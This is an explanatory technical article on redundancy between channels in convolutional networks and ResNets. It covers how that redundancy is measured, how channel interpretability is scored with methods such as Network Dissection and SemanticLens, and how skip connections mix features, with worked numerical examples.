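# Redundant channels in convolutional networks, and whether decorrelating them makes features easier to interpret

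## Channels, correlation and what it means for a feature to be interpretable

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, used mostly for images, that passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer produces several parallel outputs, called channels, and each channel registers where in the image some pattern occurs. The channels of a trained network are often redundant, meaning that the values of some can be predicted fairly well from the values of others. One hypothesis is that this redundancy makes trained networks harder to understand, and that penalising correlation between channels during training produces features that a person can tell apart and name. A feature here is any property of the input that the network represents, whether in one channel or across several. A concept is a property that a person would recognise and have a word for. Much of the disagreement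 about the hypothesis is about how far features and concepts coincide.

### From a small image to a residual block

A convolutional layer processes an image with a kernel, which is a small grid of weights. The kernel slides across the image, and at each location the layer multiplies every weight by the pixel under it and adds up the products (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*). For example, consider a greyscale image of four by four pixels whose left half is black (0) and whose right half is white (1). A two-by-two kernel with −1 in its left column and +1 in its right column fits on this image in nine places, so it produces a three-by-three grid in which every row is 0, 2, 0. The 2s mark the vertical edge. This grid is a feature map, and the output that the kernel computes, on this image or any other, is one channel.

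A layer with 64 kernels has 64 output channels. When the input has several channels (red, green and blue, or the output of an earlier layer), each kernel has a separate slice of weights for each input channel, and the layer sums the resulting maps position by position. Every output channel is therefore computed from the same inputs, so two of them can easily end up carrying much the same information.

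Between convolutions come two simpler operations. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces every negative value with zero: ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). If we flip the signs in the edge kernel, its map on the example image reads 0, −2, 0 in every row, and the ReLU blanks it out completely. Batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training, puts each channel on a standard scale:

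$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mathrm{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x]}}, \qquad y = \gamma \hat{x} + \beta$$

In a convolutional layer, batch normalisation computes each channel's mean and variance over all images in the current training batch and all positions in the feature map. The network learns one γ and one β per channel, so it can undo the standardisation where that helps. If the example image is the whole batch, the edge channel has mean 2/3 and standard deviation 0.94, and its rows become −0.71, 1.41, −0.71 before γ and β are applied.

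The networks that matter most for this topic are ResNets, short for residual networks, from He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. Their starting point was an odd failure. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a plain 34-layer network misclassified 28.54% of images while an 18-layer one misclassified 27.94%, and the deeper network did worse even on its own training data. Their fix was to group layers into blocks and add each block's input to its output:

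$$y = x + F(x)$$

Here F is two or three convolutions, each followed by batch normalisation, with a ReLU between convolutions. Another ReLU follows the addition. The path that carries x around F is called a skip connection. Adding skip connections reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.03%. Each block adds x and F(x) channel by channel. For example, if the edge channel of x holds 0, 2, 0 and the same channel of F(x) holds 0, −1, 0, the sum is 0, 1, 0. The block therefore adds to a running total, called the residual stream, instead of computing its output from scratch, and passes that total to the next block. Where the number of channels changes between blocks, the skip connection either pads x with zeros or applies a small learned projection.

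### Covariance and correlation between channels

Write $a_i(n,p)$ for the value of channel i on image n at position p, with N images, P positions, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ for the channel's mean and standard deviation over all of them. The covariance of two channels, and their correlation, are

$$\mathrm{Cov}(i,j)=\frac{1}{NP}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\bigl(a_i(n,p)-\mu_i\bigr)\bigl(a_j(n,p)-\mu_j\bigr), \qquad \rho_{ij}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(i,j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

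Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and doesn't depend on scale. Suppose the example layer has a second kernel with −1 and +1 in its top row and zeros below. On the half-black image, its map is 0, 1, 0 in every row, half the edge channel's values. The two maps have a covariance of 4/9 and a correlation of 1. Batch normalisation standardises each channel separately, so it makes the two maps identical rather than removing the overlap.

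Decorrelation means making the covariances between different channels small or zero. One way to do this is whitening, a linear transformation that makes the channels uncorrelated and gives each a variance of one. Ioffe and Szegedy discuss whitening but decide against it because it takes too much computation. It requires the full covariance matrix and its inverse square root at every step. A training batch also often holds fewer samples than a layer has activations, in which case the matrix has no inverse.

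We would expect the correlation between two channels that detect different features to differ somewhat from zero. If we add a kernel for horizontal edges and a second image, black on top and white below, the vertical-edge channel fires only on the first image and the horizontal-edge channel only on the second. Their correlation over both images is −0.2 because they are never active together.

The correlation also depends on where in the network and over which samples it is computed, and it means little unless both are stated. Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, treat every spatial position as a sample, as in the formula above, and read the channels straight after the convolution, before batch normalisation, ReLU and the skip connection's addition. At that point the edge kernel and its sign-flipped twin have a correlation of −1. After the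 ReLU, each keeps only its own kind of edge, and the correlation is much weaker. When Safaai and colleagues relate channels to the classification task, they average each feature map to a single number per image, which also changes the correlation. A channel for dogs' ears and a channel for dogs' paws seldom fire at the same position, but their averages rise and fall together from image to image.

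### Two claims that are easy to run together

The hypothesis is that redundancy makes a network's representations hard to read, and that reducing correlation during training makes them easier to read.

In *SaliencyDecor*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues (2026) argue that redundancy makes saliency maps harder to read and that decorrelation makes them clearer. A saliency map is an image that shows how strongly each input pixel affects the network's output, usually computed from the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels. When several dimensions of a representation encode the same information, they say, the gradient spreads over all of them, and the map is blurred and noisy. They therefore whiten the representation during training, in groups of 64 dimensions, and add a penalty for any remaining correlation.

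The claim that redundant channels make a network harder to interpret does not imply that decorrelating them makes it easier, or vice versa. A penalty on correlation might replace redundant channels with ones that are no more readable. A decorrelation method might also work for reasons unrelated to redundancy. SaliencyDecor, for example, also trains the network to give the same answer when the least important parts of the image are hidden, and that alone could sharpen a saliency map. A saliency map describes the sensitivity of the whole network to its input, so a cleaner map is not by itself evidence that any single channel has become easier to name. Lower correlation or higher accuracy is not evidence for either claim unless someone also measures readability.

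### Channels with one meaning, channels with several

The simplest interpretable network would have one concept per channel, making each channel monosemantic. The literature mostly says "neuron" or "unit", which for a convolutional layer usually means a channel. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) defines the term strictly: a monosemantic neuron activates if and only if a certain feature is present, which rules out both false alarms and misses.

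A polysemantic channel responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes polysemantic neurons from the broader class of "multifaceted" neurons, which fire for many types of feature. A channel that fires for cats seen from the front and cats seen from the side is multifaceted but easy to label, whereas one that fires for cats and car bonnets is polysemantic.

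The leading explanation for why training produces this is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has channels by using overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in very small networks on synthetic data. In one experiment, the network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

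The pentagon fits five features into two dimensions, but their directions overlap. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so when one feature is on at full strength, a reading along a neighbour's direction is about 0.31 even if the neighbour's feature is absent. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. A ReLU can filter out small amounts of it, and if features are rarely on at the same time, the errors seldom add up. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so high-dimensional spaces can hold far more features with little interference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are the likely candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions with less interference.

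Superposition forces some channels to be polysemantic because the layer represents more features than it has channels. Channels can also be polysemantic without superposition, since a layer with more channels than features can still represent those features along directions that do not align with individual channels. The two also require different evidence. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* calls polysemanticity a local notion, which one can establish by studying a single neuron, and superposition a global one, which requires counting more features than neurons.

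A layer can have both redundancy, which means fewer independent signals than channels, and superposition, which means more features than channels. For example, copying each dimension of the two-dimensional pentagon into a second channel gives a layer with five features and four channels, two of which are duplicates. Deleting the duplicates removes the redundancy but leaves five features in two channels.

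### Three meanings of "separable"

Papers on decorrelation often claim that it makes features more separable, but "separable" can refer to at least three different properties. In a layer with two channels, the first might equal s + w and the second s − w before the ReLU, where s stands for the concept of stripes and w for wheels.

Classes are linearly separable if a weighted sum of channels, compared with a threshold, can tell them apart. In the example layer, half the sum of the two channels is s, so a classifier can pick out zebras by their stripes. A network needs linear separability to be accurate, but separability is almost no evidence that the channels are readable, because the next layer can undo any invertible remixing of them.

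Concepts occupy distinct directions if each has its own direction in the space of activations and none of these directions is a linear combination of the others. In Elhage and colleagues' formulation, a representation is free of superposition when $W^{T}W$ is invertible, where the columns of $W$ are the feature directions. The example layer also meets this condition, since stripes lie along (1, 1) and wheels along (1, −1), which are even perpendicular. Someone who knew these two directions could read both concepts from the layer perfectly, but finding the directions is hard.

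In the strictest sense, a layer is interpretable if each channel holds one concept. Elhage and colleagues call such a representation basis-aligned, meaning that each feature direction has a single nonzero entry. The example layer fails this test because both channels respond to both concepts. Elhage et al. point out that it makes sense to ask for alignment only where the architecture singles out the channel directions, as a ReLU does by acting on each channel separately. Even then, alignment is not guaranteed. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, explicitly pursue this alignment with a module that whitens a layer and matches its axes to concepts chosen in advance.

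So a method can improve separability, in the sense of cleaner class boundaries, without making individual channels any easier to interpret.

### Scoring a channel against labelled concepts

Interpretability is a matter of human judgement, so it can be measured either by asking people or by using a procedure that approximates their judgement. The best-known such procedure is *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017). It scores each channel using Broden, a set of images that people have labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, with objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours.

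1. Record the channel's feature map on every image, and find the threshold that only 0.5% of all its values exceed.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and keep the region at or above the threshold. This is the channel's active region, M.
3. For each concept c, compare M with the region L that carries the label c, using intersection over union across the whole data set:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

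If the active region covers three pixels and the label covers four, with two in common, the score is 2/5, or 0.4. Bau and colleagues count a channel as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, but they report that other thresholds give the same ranking of networks. If several concepts pass, the channel gets the label of the highest-scoring one. A layer's score is its number of "unique detectors", which is the number of different concepts its channels detect.

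The score measures something other than accuracy. When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to one layer's channels, the number of unique detectors fell by 80%, though the layer held exactly the same information. But the score counts each concept only once. Ten channels that all detect only dogs add one to the count, so a redundant layer scores low even if every channel in it is perfectly readable. If a channel fires for both dogs and wheels, the method records only the better match, and it doesn't count a channel whose concept is missing from Broden. Human raters only partly agreed with the method. For the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, they accepted 71% of the method's labels as descriptive, compared with 91% of labels that people had written. For the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%.

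### Scoring a channel by the images that activate it

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no labelled regions. SemanticLens collects the images that activate a channel most strongly, crops each to the part that drives the activation, and feeds the crops to a second network that turns pictures with similar content into similar vectors. One such network is CLIP, which was trained on images paired with captions. Another is DINOv2, which was trained on images alone and is the default for the readability scores. The similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

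Clarity is the average similarity between all pairs of a channel's top images. For n images with vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$,

$$I_{\text{clarity}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

For polysemanticity, a clustering algorithm splits the same images into two groups, and the score is one minus the similarity of the groups' summed vectors $u_1$ and $u_2$:

$$I_{\text{poly}} = 1 - \cos(u_1, u_2)$$

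The algorithm always finds two groups. In a channel with one theme, the groups look alike and the score stays near zero, but if half the images show violins and half show motorbikes, the score is high.

Redundancy belongs to a set of m channels. Each channel k has an average vector $\vartheta_k$ over its top images. One finds each channel's closest match among the others and averages those similarities:

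$$I_{\text{red}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max_{j \neq k} \cos(\vartheta_k, \vartheta_j)$$

This quantity differs from the correlation defined earlier. It compares another network's representations of the channels' top images and ignores the channels' values on all other images. Dreyer and colleagues warn that semantically redundant channels may not be functionally redundant. For example, a channel for zebra stripes and a channel for a striped fish look similar, but a network that has to distinguish the two animals needs both.

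To check the scores against people's judgements, they recruited more than 218 participants online. Some picked the odd one out of three groups of images, some rated how clear a channel's common theme was, and some counted the themes they saw. The computed scores correlated with these judgements at above 0.74, which is good agreement. However, the researchers discarded the results of participants who did badly on control questions, leaving 59 of 108 in the odd-one-out study. The studies also covered only similarity, clarity and polysemanticity. The redundancy score has some indirect support because it uses the similarity measure, but no one asked participants to judge how redundant a set of channels was.

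### Asking people directly

The alternative is to score a unit by how well people can predict its activations. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) makes the pragmatic argument that many everyday categories have no necessary and sufficient conditions, so one may as well measure human judgement. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports the largest such study of its time, with over 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine networks. A participant sees nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then picks which of two new images activates it more. The unit's score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 0.5.

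With natural photographs as the examples, all nine networks scored about 0.8, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, a design from almost a decade earlier. Those scores come from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new images are the most extreme in the data set. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose less extreme images, scores dropped sharply. A high score on the easy task therefore shows only that people can recognise the images that activate a channel most strongly, not that they know what the channel does on an ordinary image. Nor does it show that the channel has a single meaning. If the nine examples include both violins and motorbikes, a participant can correctly pick a new image of a motorbike even though the channel is polysemantic.

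## How redundancy between channels is measured, and how much there is

Researchers measure redundancy in several ways, which often give different results. Some methods compare the weights that produce the channels, and others compare the channels' values on real images. Some compare two channels at a time, while others measure how well many channels together predict another.

### Comparing the weights

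The measure that takes the least computation is the cosine of the angle between two kernels' weight vectors, which requires no images. Ayinde, Inanc and Zurada (2019), in *On Correlation of Features Extracted by Deep Neural Networks*, used it to count redundant kernels. Their algorithm starts with each kernel in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters, as long as the average cosine between their members exceeds a threshold τ. One kernel per cluster counts as distinct and the rest count as redundant, so if 64 kernels end up in 40 clusters, 24 are redundant.

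They applied the method to four VGG networks, which are stacks of convolutional layers without skip connections. The networks were trained to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes.

| Network | Convolutional layers | Redundant at τ = 0.4 | Redundant at τ = 0.7 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 8 | 34.0% | 12.8% | 92.09% |
| VGG-13 | 10 | 37.8% | 12.9% | 93.65% |
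| VGG-16 | 13 | 58.8% | 37.2% | 93.51% |
| VGG-19 | 16 | 72.4% | 60.3% | 93.24% |

The amount of redundancy measured depends heavily on the threshold, but the deeper networks are more redundant at either setting. Ayinde and colleagues suggest that redundancy may go with poorer generalisation, but four networks with accuracies within 1.6 points of each other are weak evidence for that, and the least redundant network was also the least accurate. They also found that in fully connected networks for handwritten digits, the number of redundant units grew almost linearly with layer width. It also grew with depth for some activation functions, such as the sigmoid, but not for the ReLU.

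Comparing weights can miss redundancy, because two very different kernels can produce the same feature map. On the half-black, half-white image used earlier, the kernel with −1 and +1 in its top row and zeros below gives rows of 0, 1, 0. A kernel with zeros on top and −1 and +1 in its bottom row gives the same map, because every row of the image is the same. Yet the cosine between the two kernels is 0.

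More generally, the covariance of two channels before the ReLU is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(i,j) = w_i^{T}\,\Sigma\,w_j$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the input patches that the kernels read. Perpendicular weights guarantee uncorrelated channels only if Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, which means that the inputs are uncorrelated and all vary equally. Real images are nothing like this, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

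Belmekki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Map Similarity Reduction in Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved a related result for one-dimensional inputs and then ran simulations in which they pushed random pairs of kernels towards being perpendicular. The feature maps became less similar in 61% to 92% of runs, depending on the kernel size and the optimiser. In the other runs they became more similar, sometimes enormously so. Belmekki and colleagues conclude that kernel similarity and feature map similarity are not correlated. That seems too strong, since their simulations show an average correlation of between 0.25 and 0.67. Kernel similarity is a rough guide to redundancy, but a layer with perpendicular kernels can still have many redundant channels.

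### Correlating the activations

The direct alternative is to run images through the network and compute the correlation ρ between every pair of channels. Safaai and colleagues convert each correlation into an amount of shared information:

$$I(i;j) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1-\rho_{ij}^{2}\right)$$

With natural logarithms, the result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A correlation of 0.5 gives −½ ln 0.75, or 0.14 nats. A correlation of 0.9 gives −½ ln 0.19, or 0.83 nats, nearly six times as much. The formula ignores the sign of ρ, so a kernel and its negative count as duplicates, whereas Ayinde and colleagues' algorithm would never merge them.

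The formula is exact only if the two channels are jointly Gaussian. Otherwise it captures only their linear relationship. For example, suppose one channel, read before the ReLU, is positive where the image goes from dark to light and negative where it goes from light to dark, and another channel measures the strength of the edge regardless of its direction. If both kinds of edge are equally common and equally strong, the two channels are uncorrelated, even though the second is the absolute value of the first.

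Safaai and colleagues computed this quantity for three networks: ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2, a compact design for mobile devices. They trained each one five times from different random seeds on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and took all measurements on the same 5,000 training images. Their overlap score for a channel is its average shared information with all the other channels in its layer. Over six layers of an ordinary ResNet-18, the score averaged 0.103 nats, as much as if every pair of channels had a correlation of 0.43. (A training penalty on the same score reduced it by up to two thirds.)

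Different distributions of overlap can give the same average. Suppose one channel in a layer of 64 has a near-copy with ρ = 0.9 and no correlation with the other 62. Its score is 0.83/63, or 0.013 nats. Each channel in a second layer of 64, where every pair has a correlation of 0.16, gets the same score. But the near-copy accounts for 81% of its partner's variance, while in the second layer all 63 peers together account for only 15% of any one channel's variance.

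### Predicting one channel from many others

That percentage is itself a measure of redundancy. For a channel i and a set S of its peers, the share of the channel's variance that the best linear combination of those peers explains is

$$R^2 = r^{T} C^{-1} r$$

where r lists the channel's correlations with the members of S, and C is the matrix of the members' correlations with one another.

Safaai and colleagues measured how many peers it takes to reproduce a channel. They added one peer at a time until the set predicted the channel to within 5% of what all the peers could achieve, or until they had added ten peers. In the layers nearest the input, 28% to 48% of channels needed only one peer, which they interpret as a single near-duplicate. In the deepest convolutional layers, 67% to 78% of channels reached the limit of ten. The average set grew from about 1.5 peers near the input to between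 7 and 8 in the deepest layers.

These sets are defined relative to the variance that all of a channel's peers explain together, not to perfect reproduction. If all the peers together explain 20% of a channel's variance and the best one alone explains 19%, the channel counts as needing a single peer, although it has no near-duplicate. The figures are therefore a better measure of how widely redundancy spreads across a layer than of how much there is.

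Training accounts for some of the spread. Safaai and colleagues followed ten ResNet-18 networks through 100 passes over the training data, measuring six layers in each. The average set grew from 3.1 peers before training to 4.3 afterwards, and the share of channels at the limit grew from 6.7% to 19.5%.

Henry, Deliège and colleagues (2025), in *LinDeps*, use linear prediction to delete channels outright. Their method works through a layer as follows:

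1. Pick the channel with the largest values overall.
2. Add the channel with the largest remainder after subtracting everything that the channels already picked can predict, and repeat.
3. When the remainders are practically zero, delete all the channels not yet picked, since they are linear combinations of the others.
4. Adjust the next layer's weights so that it computes the same output from the channels that are left.

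On a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, this removed 24.9% of the parameters and left accuracy at 93.68%. The deletions would include any channel that is zero on every image, because zero is a linear combination of any other channels. When Henry and colleagues allowed larger remainders, they removed 34.9% of the parameters and lost about one point of accuracy. At the loosest setting they removed 64.2%, and accuracy fell to 23.2%. They did not retrain the network after deleting channels, so these figures show how much can be removed from the trained network, not how small a network could be and still learn the task.

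Henry and colleagues also tried their method on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but only after another pruning method had removed a large part of the network. Their method then saved at most another 0.17 percentage points of computation. Little can be inferred from this about how redundant an unpruned ResNet-50 is.

### Comparing which images look alike

Bonet, Ortega and colleagues (2021), in *Channel redundancy and overlap in convolutional neural networks with channel-wise NNK graphs*, compare channels by which images have similar feature maps in each. For each image and each channel, they list the other images with the most similar feature maps. They then shorten the list with non-negative kernel regression (NNK), which drops an image if a closer one lies in roughly the same direction. Two channels overlap if their lists contain the same images. Because the method compares only these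 lists, it can detect nonlinear relationships between channels.

In a small network with six convolutional layers of 16 channels each, tested on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, overlap between channels was high in the early layers and lowest in the last one. In the last layer, a few channels still shared many neighbours, while others were nearly independent. For one image, two channels had three neighbours in common, and the neighbours in both tended to show vehicles and light or blue backgrounds. A third channel shared none of these neighbours, and its own came from other classes.

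Ayinde and colleagues compared whole networks and found more redundancy in the deeper ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict the decline that Bonet and colleagues found from layer to layer within a single network. The decline also fits with Safaai and colleagues' results. If later layers have fewer near-duplicates and more large groups of channels that jointly predict one another, pairs of channels will overlap less in those layers, even though the layers may be no less redundant.

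Bonet and colleagues also varied dropout, which switches off random activations during training to prevent overfitting. More dropout led to less overlap in the middle layers. But in the last convolutional layer, the networks with more overlap had lower test error. This is evidence against treating all redundancy as a defect, but it doesn't show that overlap improves accuracy, because the networks differed only in their dropout rate.

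Shared neighbours are weaker evidence of redundancy than accurate prediction. A channel for dogs' ears and a channel for dogs' paws might both have other dogs as neighbours, even though neither feature map can replace the other.

### Relevance to the task and replaceability by peers

A channel can be important to the task and still be easy to replace. Suppose a layer has five channels that detect dogs' ears. Each is highly informative about whether the image shows a dog, but the network could lose any one of them with little harm. The only channel that detects some unusual texture might be less informative about the class, but no other channel could replace it.

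Safaai and colleagues call these two properties task relevance and local replaceability. They measure relevance by correlating a channel's average activation on each image with the network's margin, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. They then convert the correlation into nats with the same formula as before. For replaceability, they use the channel's overlap with its peers and its input capture, which is how much of the variation in its input it passes on.

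In trained networks, relevance and replaceability were almost unrelated. The correlation between relevance and input capture averaged 0.01, and overlap with peers was about as weakly related to relevance. In untrained networks, the correlation between relevance and input capture was about 0.7, so training weakens the relationship. In a set of ResNet-18 networks tracked throughout training, some correlation still remained at the end (0.22).

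To test replaceability directly, they removed 2,720 channels one at a time, without retraining, and measured how much the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) increased. They then replaced each removed channel with a linear prediction from eight of its peers. If removing a channel raises the loss by 0.010 and the prediction reduces that increase to 0.003, the prediction has reversed 70% of the increase.

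Among channels whose removal raised the loss by more than 0.001, the substitute helped in 84.3% of cases and reversed a median of 68.7% of that increase. For channels whose removal raised the loss by more than 0.005, the figures were 89.9% and 79.9%. So even channels the network relied on could largely be reproduced from their neighbours.

Recovery correlated more strongly with how predictable a channel was from its peers (rank correlation 0.42) than with its task relevance (0.23). Among channels of similar relevance, the correlation with predictability fell to 0.22, and recovery no longer correlated with relevance.

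However, these measures poorly predict how much damage removing a channel does. Input capture and overlap with peers together explained less than 4% of the variation in damage. When two channels had similar input capture, removing the one with more overlap did less damage in 55.3% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

Safaai and colleagues also removed many channels at once and briefly retrained the networks. Choosing channels by replaceability preserved more accuracy than choosing them by relevance in all three networks. But in a wider comparison of methods, random removal beat the best replaceability ranking on VGG-16 and slightly beat the best relevance ranking on ResNet-18. The substitution test is therefore better evidence than these results that the distinction between replaceability and relevance matters.

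### Prunable units, redundant units and the effect of width

*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2021) makes a related distinction between prunable and redundant units. It calls a set of units prunable if removing them hardly changes the network's output, and redundant if their activations are linear combinations of the activations of other units in the layer. Neither property implies the other.

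To show this, they start with a narrow network whose last hidden layer has activations u and output weights θ, and they double the width of that layer without changing the output:

- If the new units copy u and have output weights of zero, half the layer is both redundant and prunable.
- If the new units carry unrelated signals v and have output weights of zero, they are prunable but not redundant.
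- If the new units copy u, and the two copies have output weights of ½(θ + b) and ½(θ − b) for some large number b, half the layer is redundant but not prunable.

For example, let u = 1, θ = 2 and b = 100 in the last case. The two copies then have weights of 51 and −49, which together give the correct output of 2. Removing the second copy changes the output to 51, and removing the first changes it to −49. One copy could replace both, but only if its weight were changed to 2. A test that only deletes channels can therefore miss redundancy, which is why Safaai and colleagues' substitutes are informative.

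Casper and colleagues measured prunability by removing random units until 20% of the network's predictions changed. To measure redundancy, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. If 40 directions capture 95% of the variance in a layer of 64 channels, the layer has 24 redundant channels. This method accounts for all the channels at once, but it leaves out the last 5% of the variance, which can include faint signals that matter to the task.

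They then trained networks at widths from a quarter to four times the standard size. If frivolous units, their term for both kinds, made up a constant share of the network, their number would double whenever the width doubled. On ImageNet, with ResNet-18 and versions of Inception-v3, each doubling of the width multiplied the number of prunable units by 3.15 to 3.86. The number of redundant units grew by a factor of 1.79 to 2.20, roughly in proportion to the width. On CIFAR-10, with AlexNet and ResNet-56, the factors were 1.97 to 2.69 for prunable units and 2.21 to 2.59 for redundant ones. Wider networks therefore contain more redundant units, but the redundant share of the layer does not always rise by much.

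Whether extra width produces prunable or redundant units depends partly on the starting weights. As AlexNets were made wider, those initialised with small random weights developed more prunable units, while those initialised with larger weights developed more redundant ones. Redundancy also grew with width in networks that had to memorise random labels, where there is nothing to generalise, so redundancy in a layer is not a sign that the network has learned anything useful about images.

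In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) found that the last hidden layer of wide convolutional networks contains groups of neurons that carry identical information and differ only by independent noise. The number of groups grows linearly with the width of the layer once it passes a critical width. The redundant neurons appear only when the network is trained with regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, and reaches zero training error. Casper and colleagues found that redundancy grew with width even without regularisation. The two results are compatible if noisy copies are only one form of redundancy, since principal component analysis counts any linear overlap.

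Casper and colleagues also checked whether the frivolous units in wide networks made those networks harder to interpret. They generated images that strongly activate individual units in narrow and wide networks, then measured how much neighbouring pixels differed, on the assumption that smoother images are easier to interpret. Smoothness differed between the narrow and wide networks, but neither had consistently smoother images across layers. This is only weak evidence against a link between redundancy and interpretability, because smoothness is a crude measure of interpretability and they didn't ask people to interpret the images.

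### Redundancy spread over many channels

Pairwise correlations can make a completely redundant channel look almost independent. Suppose a layer has ten uncorrelated channels, each with variance one, and an eleventh that is their sum divided by √10. The eleventh channel's correlation with each of the others is 1/√10, or about 0.32, which for Gaussian channels corresponds to about 0.05 nats of mutual information per pair. A search for pairs with a correlation above 0.5 would find none. Yet the ten channels together predict the eleventh perfectly, so the layer could do without it.

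Henry and colleagues raise this objection to pruning methods that compare two channels at a time. It is most serious in the deep layers, where Safaai and colleagues found that most channels need many peers. Even their search may have missed some of this redundancy, because it considered only the peers with the highest individual correlations. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) found other signs that information is spread widely in deep layers. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, they report that a random 20% of the units in a ResNet-50's second-to-last layer came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

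If every correlation in a layer is exactly zero, then R² is zero for any set of peers, and no channel is a linear combination of the others. But many small correlations can add up to a large R². For uncorrelated peers, R² is the sum of the squared correlations, so 400 peers that each have a correlation of 0.05 with a channel give an R² of 400 × 0.0025 = 1. A training method could therefore reduce every correlation in a 512-channel layer to 0.05 or less and still leave a channel that the others predict perfectly.

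## What skip connections do to redundancy and to readable features

In a plain convolutional network, the numbering of the channels is arbitrary. Shuffling a layer's channels, and the next layer's weights to match, doesn't change what the network computes. Skip connections keep the numbering consistent across a stage, which is a run of blocks with the same number of channels, because they add channel 18 of one block's output to channel 18 of the next. It therefore makes sense to ask what one channel does from block to block in a ResNet.

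### Copying, mixing and overwriting

Suppose a channel enters a block with the row 0, 2, 0, where the 2 marks an edge. The row that leaves the block depends on F(x), the block's own contribution.

- If F(x) is 0, 0, 0, the result is 0, 2, 0, and the block has copied the channel.
- If F(x) is 0, 0, 3, where the 3 marks some other pattern, the result is 0, 2, 3. The channel now responds to both patterns.
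- If F(x) is 0, −2, 3, the result is 0, 0, 3, and the new pattern has overwritten the edge.

Chu, Yang and Tadinada (2017), in *Visualizing Residual Networks*, followed individual channels through a ResNet-50 by collecting the nine images that most strongly activated each channel after each block. In the last stage, the top nine images for channel 1660 included one tandem bicycle after the first block, six after the second and nine after the third. They picked this channel because it was striking, but randomly chosen channels also changed, including one that went from seven men in suits to nine. In the first stage, one random channel barely changed, while another went from slightly curved lines to loops and tighter curves. A person labelling channel 1660 would therefore find it obscure or obvious depending on the block.

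Longon (2024), in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, measured how often each kind of update happens. For each channel, he synthesised one image that strongly activates the skip path's contribution, $X_I$, and another that strongly activates the block's own contribution, $X_B$. He then compared how strongly the channel's output after the addition, O, responds to the two:

$$M = \frac{O(X_I)}{O(X_B)}$$

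The "mix ratio" is a channel's output on the first image divided by its output on the second. If the outputs are 6 and 2, the ratio is 3, and the channel mostly carries its input forward. A ratio near 1 means the channel responds about equally to both images, and a ratio near 0 means the block has overwritten the input.

Overwriting dominates in the downsampling blocks, while most ordinary blocks have a broader spread of ratios. A downsampling block is the first block of each later stage. It halves the resolution and doubles the number of channels, so its skip path applies a learned projection instead of copying the input.

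A mixed channel might be polysemantic, or it might respond to one pattern at two sizes, which would make it multifaceted and fairly easy to label. In *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, Longon (2025) looked for the second kind. A channel passed if its mix ratio was between 2/3 and 3/2 and if enlarging the input's preferred image increased the block's contribution.

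| Block | Channels | Type | Mix ratios | Channels passing the test for two sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 64 | Ordinary | Spread out | 6 |
| 2.0 | 128 | Downsampling | Mostly overwriting | 2 |
| 2.1 | 128 | Ordinary | Spread out | 23 |
| 3.0 | 256 | Downsampling | Mostly overwriting | 0 |
| 3.1 | 256 | Ordinary | Spread out | 46 |
| 4.0 | 512 | Downsampling | Mostly overwriting | 0 |
| 4.1 | 512 | Ordinary | All in the lowest bin, 0 to 0.25 | 0 |

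In block 3.1, the passing channels include several that respond to small and large versions of the same slanted cylinder. But the counts vary between studies. The 2024 study found at least four such channels in block 2.0, while the 2025 study found two despite using a looser test. Longon notes that the results can vary because the image synthesis is partly random.

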